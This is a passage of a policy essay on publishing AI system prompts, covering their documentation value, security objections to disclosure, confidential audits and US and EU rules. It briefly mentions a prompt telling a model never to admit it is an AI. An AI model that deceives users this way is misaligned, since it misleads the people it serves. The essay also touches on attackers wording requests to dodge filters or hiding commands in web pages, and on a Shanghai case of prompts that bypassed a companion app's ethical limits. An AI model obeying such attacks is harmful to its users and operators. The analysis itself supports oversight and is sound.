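Published prompts also help people use the products. Willison has compared them to documentation that the companies never thought to write. A developer who tells a model to answer in French, for example, would want to know whether the company has placed other instructions above that one. Willison found such a hidden prompt in OpenAI's API and objected mainly because it was undocumented. Willison would have been much more comfortable with the prompt if its exact contents were known.

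Comparing versions can also explain why something stopped working. Many users found that the skill files they had written for particular jobs gave worse results with Fable and Opus 5. Breunig describes a reviewer who got much better presentations after deleting much of such a file. Anthropic also cut detail from its own search rules for Fable 5.1, which suggests that users might try the same with their skill files.

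Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes and question changes. Anyone who reads Anthropic's published prompt can notice that its 1929 cutoff for song lyrics is out of date. Fable 5's prompt told Claude not to encourage users to rely on it or to keep talking, and most of that passage is missing from Fable 5.1's. Breunig wonders whether the passage had made conversations end abruptly or, less charitably, had reduced use of the product. The newer prompt still tells Claude not to ask people to stay when they are ready to leave, so Anthropic didn't drop the idea completely.

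Conitzer and Leben add that companies can use public instructions to show each other that they take ethics seriously. Without such signals, each might cut its safeguards for fear that its competitors already had. The signals would work better if more companies published their instructions. Still, instructions don't seem to need to be public to be decent. OpenAI doesn't publish the prompts for its main chatbots, yet they had almost no problematic labels in the AISPA audit.

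### Reasons to keep the text private

Publishing the instructions can help attackers, because someone who knows how a company describes forbidden requests can word a request to avoid that description. Conitzer and Leben accept that secrecy may be justified for instructions about planning crimes. But determined attackers can already find extracted copies, while most ordinary users don't know where to look. Conitzer and Leben also thought OpenAI hadn't tried very hard to hide its image rules.

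Anthropic's choices don't fit the security argument well either. It publishes many of its safety rules, which an attacker would presumably most like to read, and withholds most of the text about tools. Some of the tool text could help attackers, for example by showing someone who hides commands in a web page how Claude writes tool calls. It's harder to see how a limit on quotations or a rule about searching for office holders would help them.

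A company may also want to stop competitors from copying its tool instructions, since good ones take a lot of testing. Yet OpenAI and Google publish the instructions for their coding agents, where competition is intense, and competitors can read extracted copies of the chat prompts. Secrecy makes more sense for a feature that hasn't launched, and a company could delay publishing its instructions until launch.

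The text also changes constantly and depends on the user's settings, so a single page that someone updates by hand can't show what every chat contains. A company could instead let users open the text of their own session in the settings, with a short summary at the top. Neumann and colleagues recommend something similar, with a brief guide for most people, full details for those who want them, and a record of who changed what and why.

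Models don't always follow their instructions, so even the complete text of those instructions would be more useful if published with a log of the model's searches and with test results showing how often it follows each rule.

### Confidential audits

As a compromise, Lin and colleagues propose that companies submit their prompts to independent auditors before launch. The auditors would check them for manipulation, conflicts of interest, missing safeguards and unfairness. A prompt that passed could receive a certificate, and a company whose prompt failed would get a report on what to fix. The public would see whether a product was certified, but not the prompt itself.

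Confidential audits could catch an instruction to conceal the use of personal data without revealing the prompts to attackers or competitors. They would work badly for products whose prompts change every few days, unless each change triggered at least an automatic check. Auditors would also need proof that the submitted text was the text in use, since the missing Grok instruction shows that they can't assume this. Because the prompts would stay secret, outsiders couldn't question an auditor's judgement the way they can question the labels in the AISPA study.

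A certificate also wouldn't help a user understand a particular answer. A user who is refused song lyrics needs to know about the lyrics rule, even if the prompt passed an audit. Confidential review is therefore most useful for the small part of a prompt that has to stay secret, and it's a poor substitute for publishing the rest.

### US and EU rules

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It complains that an AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, because it put diversity ahead of accuracy. The order doesn't name the model, but the description fits the pictures Google's Gemini produced in 2024.

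The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) summarises its two principles as "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* explains that the second bars developers from deliberately building political or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. ChatGPT's diversity rule of late 2023 might have failed this test, because users could open the captions but could not see the rule that had shaped them.

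Companies can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, or they can use specifications, evaluations or other documents instead. Neumann and colleagues write that some governments require AI vendors to disclose system prompts, which overstates the requirement if they had this order in mind.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance on the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and told them to let staff report answers that break the principles. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions to contracting officers in May.

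GovCIO reports that companies must supply documents describing a model's training, risks and test scores, along with usage policies and user guides. A company could supply all of these without disclosing its system prompt. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) adds that agencies shouldn't demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Under these rules, companies disclose information to the agency that buys the product, and the public may never see it.

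Lin and colleagues describe a case in which a Shanghai court sentenced two developers to prison for writing system prompts that got around an AI companion app's ethical limits so that it would produce prohibited content for profit.

The EU's AI Act affects some prompts indirectly, because it requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. One prompt in the AISPA collection contained an instruction that the model never say it was an AI, and a company using such an instruction in Europe could break this rule. But Lin and colleagues found no law or standard, including the AI Act, that gives concrete guidance on what a system prompt should contain.

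The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with prompt text more directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to include the system prompt in a report on each of their most advanced models. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, not to users, so it resembles the confidential review that Lin and colleagues want. But the chapter is about severe risks, such as help with making weapons, so the officials who read these prompts have little reason to check how an assistant searches, quotes or rewrites image requests.
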